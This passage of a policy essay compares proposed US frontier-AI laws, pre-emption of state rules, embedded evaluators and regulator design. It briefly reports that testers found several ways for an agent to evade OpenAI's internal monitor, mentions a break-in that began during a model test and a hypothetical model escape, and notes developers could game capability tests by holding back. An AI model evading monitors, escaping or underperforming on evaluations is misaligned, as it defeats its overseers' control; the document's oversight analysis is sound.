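Without a budget, the Under Secretary would probably have to borrow staff from NIST or BIS, or approve plans with little scrutiny. CAISI, which only had to test models, had about $15 million for 2026. The new office would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, license verifiers, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions.

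### What the November revision changes

The July text would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. This is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, reads the clause as giving the federal framework precedence over new state laws. But Trahan's office told Saxena that the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

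Under that second reading, the clause could leave a gap of up to a year. It has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so states might be unable to enforce their own rules on frameworks before any federal duty replaced them. The July text also omits the whistleblower protections in the June draft.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The bill would pre-empt only weaker state laws, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision would widen incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. As of early December, Obernolte had not formally joined the new version.

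Industry groups want one national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the three frontier laws apply to only a handful of developers. Those three laws share most of their definitions, so complying with all of them probably costs little compared with training one model.

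Some people who like the rest of the plan still oppose pre-emption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping pre-emption of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that found SB 53 inadequate, would limit pre-emption to the specific functions that Congress takes over, such as testing models or accrediting evaluators. ARI also says that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from other lawsuits.

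A federal minimum seems safer while the new office is untested, because states could continue their own audits and deadlines if the office turned out to be slow or badly funded. This would duplicate some work and might lead to court disputes over which law is stricter. That may be hard to settle when, for example, a state has a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

### Approval before release, or government staff inside

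Two newer proposals would give the Commerce Department more control. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revision.

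| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Does the government set binding safety standards for models? | No | Models need approval | Yes |
| Can it stop a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. The regulator would almost certainly catch a missing approval, because a public release is easy to see. But a requirement tied to release would not by itself cover models used only by the developer's staff. Every launch would also have to wait for the regulator, so an office without enough testers would have to delay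 harmless products or approve them without review.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that were unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast models' capabilities grew or what went into developing them, and require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

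Limits on the growth of AI capabilities would need a standard that does not yet exist. A rule might allow a gain of 200 points every six months on the ability scale that CAISI already uses. A gain of that size would roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. But the measured gain would depend on which tests CAISI included. To stay under the limit, a developer could train for the tests it expected CAISI to leave out, or hold back on the others. A limit on inputs such as compute would be easier to check, but it would miss gains from better methods.

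The sponsors call the act a floor for state laws and emphasise that it would adapt as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy says it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. If a new model came out every two months, nine would be released before those measures began. The Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately, so during the wait the government could stop a model but would have few of the new standards to justify the decision.

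Maloy's support matters because Democrats would need votes from outside their party to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto. From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 more senators and, with every seat filled, up to 31 more representatives to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry, so the final law may well be weaker than any of these drafts.

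### Company blueprints and other homes for the regulator

AI companies have also proposed rules. OpenAI's blueprint would rely on private assessors, with a gate that depends on CAISI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated version of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank, warns that this gate would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. OpenAI also supports liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. The institute points out that the blueprint states this only as a principle, though the threat of liability is what would attach consequences to the other duties. Endorsing the principle commits OpenAI to little while the details that would cost it money are unwritten.

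ARI has published an alternative in which the government sets binding standards on a fixed cycle and does most of the checking itself, with help from private verifiers. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each field of risk, so developers could not choose a lenient one. A verifier specializing in biology could then examine every developer's biological risks by the same method, making the results comparable, but a mistake in that method would affect every company.

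A wholly separate regulator has less support in Congress so far. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposes a National AI Charter Authority modeled on bank supervision. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which AI companies would need a charter to operate and would have to renew it every ten years. The authority would manage federal testing and be funded by charter fees rather than annual spending bills. Executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, making them personally responsible for hidden breaches.

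But companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters. Every leading developer is worth far more than that, so a political vote would replace the technical decision about the most capable companies. The plan also covers union representation and the break-up of technology companies, which would make it harder to pass than a bill about testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. It would require certain companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the department order them to do so. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face. As written, the bill would probably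 not have covered that break-in, which began during a test with an unreleased model.

### What evaluators inside the companies have found

Some companies have already given outside assessors, known as resident evaluators, continuing access much like an employee's. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement for six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

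METR published its first major finding on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outside tester with access only to finished models could have measured their scores, but would have had trouble determining how much of the improvement came from the company's use of AI in its research.

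Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself increase the danger, but the public then has to trust METR, which works inside the company with its permission. A government evaluator could pass the same evidence to a regulator without publishing it.

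Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The company's interpretation of its own threshold therefore still determined when its promises took effect.

OpenAI has seen a more concrete benefit. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and discovered that nobody was monitoring reinforcement-learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. In mid-November the company announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.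 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These early results support the idea that access matters more than formal power for *finding* a problem. They come from companies that chose to let evaluators in, so they are weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The September accord behind it is voluntary, and the deadline does not specify what the auditors may see.

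### Private verifiers for about five companies

A market of private verifiers makes most sense when there are many companies to check. Public-company audits are an example, since no agency could inspect thousands of companies' accounts every year. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a profession of private verifiers.

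A verifier's independence would be fragile in a market with only five customers. If three verifiers shared the work equally, they would average 1.7 clients each, and losing one client would cost a verifier about 60% of its revenue from this work. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, but the industry would still pay them. The Under Secretary would also hesitate to revoke a licence if the two remaining firms had no spare staff. The bill requires an annual report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on the number, capacity and independence of the verifiers, which would cover some of these problems.

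The June draft's $100 million a year could probably have paid for government testers, even with computing and support staff. METR has six evaluators at Anthropic, and the same number at each of five companies would make 30 people. They would cost $9 million a year at $300,000 each, or $30 million at the $1 million that Thomas estimated for a good AI engineer. Government testers could also hold security clearances, which answers Gottheimer's objection to private testers.

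Civil-service pay rules may prevent the government from offering those salaries even if Congress provides the full amount. Officials can also order government testers to stop publishing, as they did at CAISI, but they would find it harder to silence several private organisations at once. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Several teams with different methods would be more likely to notice a new kind of failure than one team with an official checklist.

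The best arrangement for a small industry may be a permanent government team that writes the core tests and has a right of entry, together with private specialists whom the government chooses and pays. Developers could still bear the cost through a general fee. The FRONTIER Act already contains part of this arrangement, because it lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding. Fairly small amendments would let the Under Secretary also assign the verifier and would extend the fee beyond the register.

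### An office in a department or an independent commission

Reformers used to have a reason to prefer a commission, because *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court ruling, let Congress forbid the president to dismiss the members of some commissions without good cause. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without claiming cause, and her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, brought the ruling before the Court. The president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, which is partly why Thomas preferred a private board.

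A new AI commission would therefore offer only limited protection from the White House. The President could replace a commissioner who restricted a favoured company, as the White House replaced CAISI's director after four days, but would have to do so more openly than with an Under Secretary. Congress could require Senate confirmation, staggered terms and members from both parties, and a commissioner who disagreed could publish a dissent. A separate commission would also not share the Commerce Department's mission to promote trade, and the nuclear case suggests that this separation has some value.

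An office in Commerce could start sooner and share staff with CAISI and BIS. Congress could give it some of a commission's safeguards, such as Senate confirmation, a duty to publish test summaries and a budget funded by fees. The July text provides none of these for the office as a whole. It gives the emergency power to the Secretary, whom companies lobby on exports and trade, and gives the technical official only a right to be consulted.

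Courts will now examine the regulator's reading of the law more closely, whichever body Congress chooses. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, within limits that the courts enforce.

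This makes the wording of an AI bill unusually important for technical standards. The FRONTIER Act expressly requires the Under Secretary to define when a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new report, so a court should accept any reasonable definition. It includes no such instruction for counting training compute. If the Under Secretary decided to count synthetic data from an older model, a developer whose total was otherwise just below 10^26 operations could sue, and a judge would choose the better reading of the sentence. The bill also lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without defining it, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a test run in which a model escaped for ten minutes and harmed nobody.

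Congress could add a sentence that directs the regulator to set the counting rule and the definition and revise them each year, and that lets it lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. If Congress wrote the rule and the definition into the statute, they would soon be out of date.
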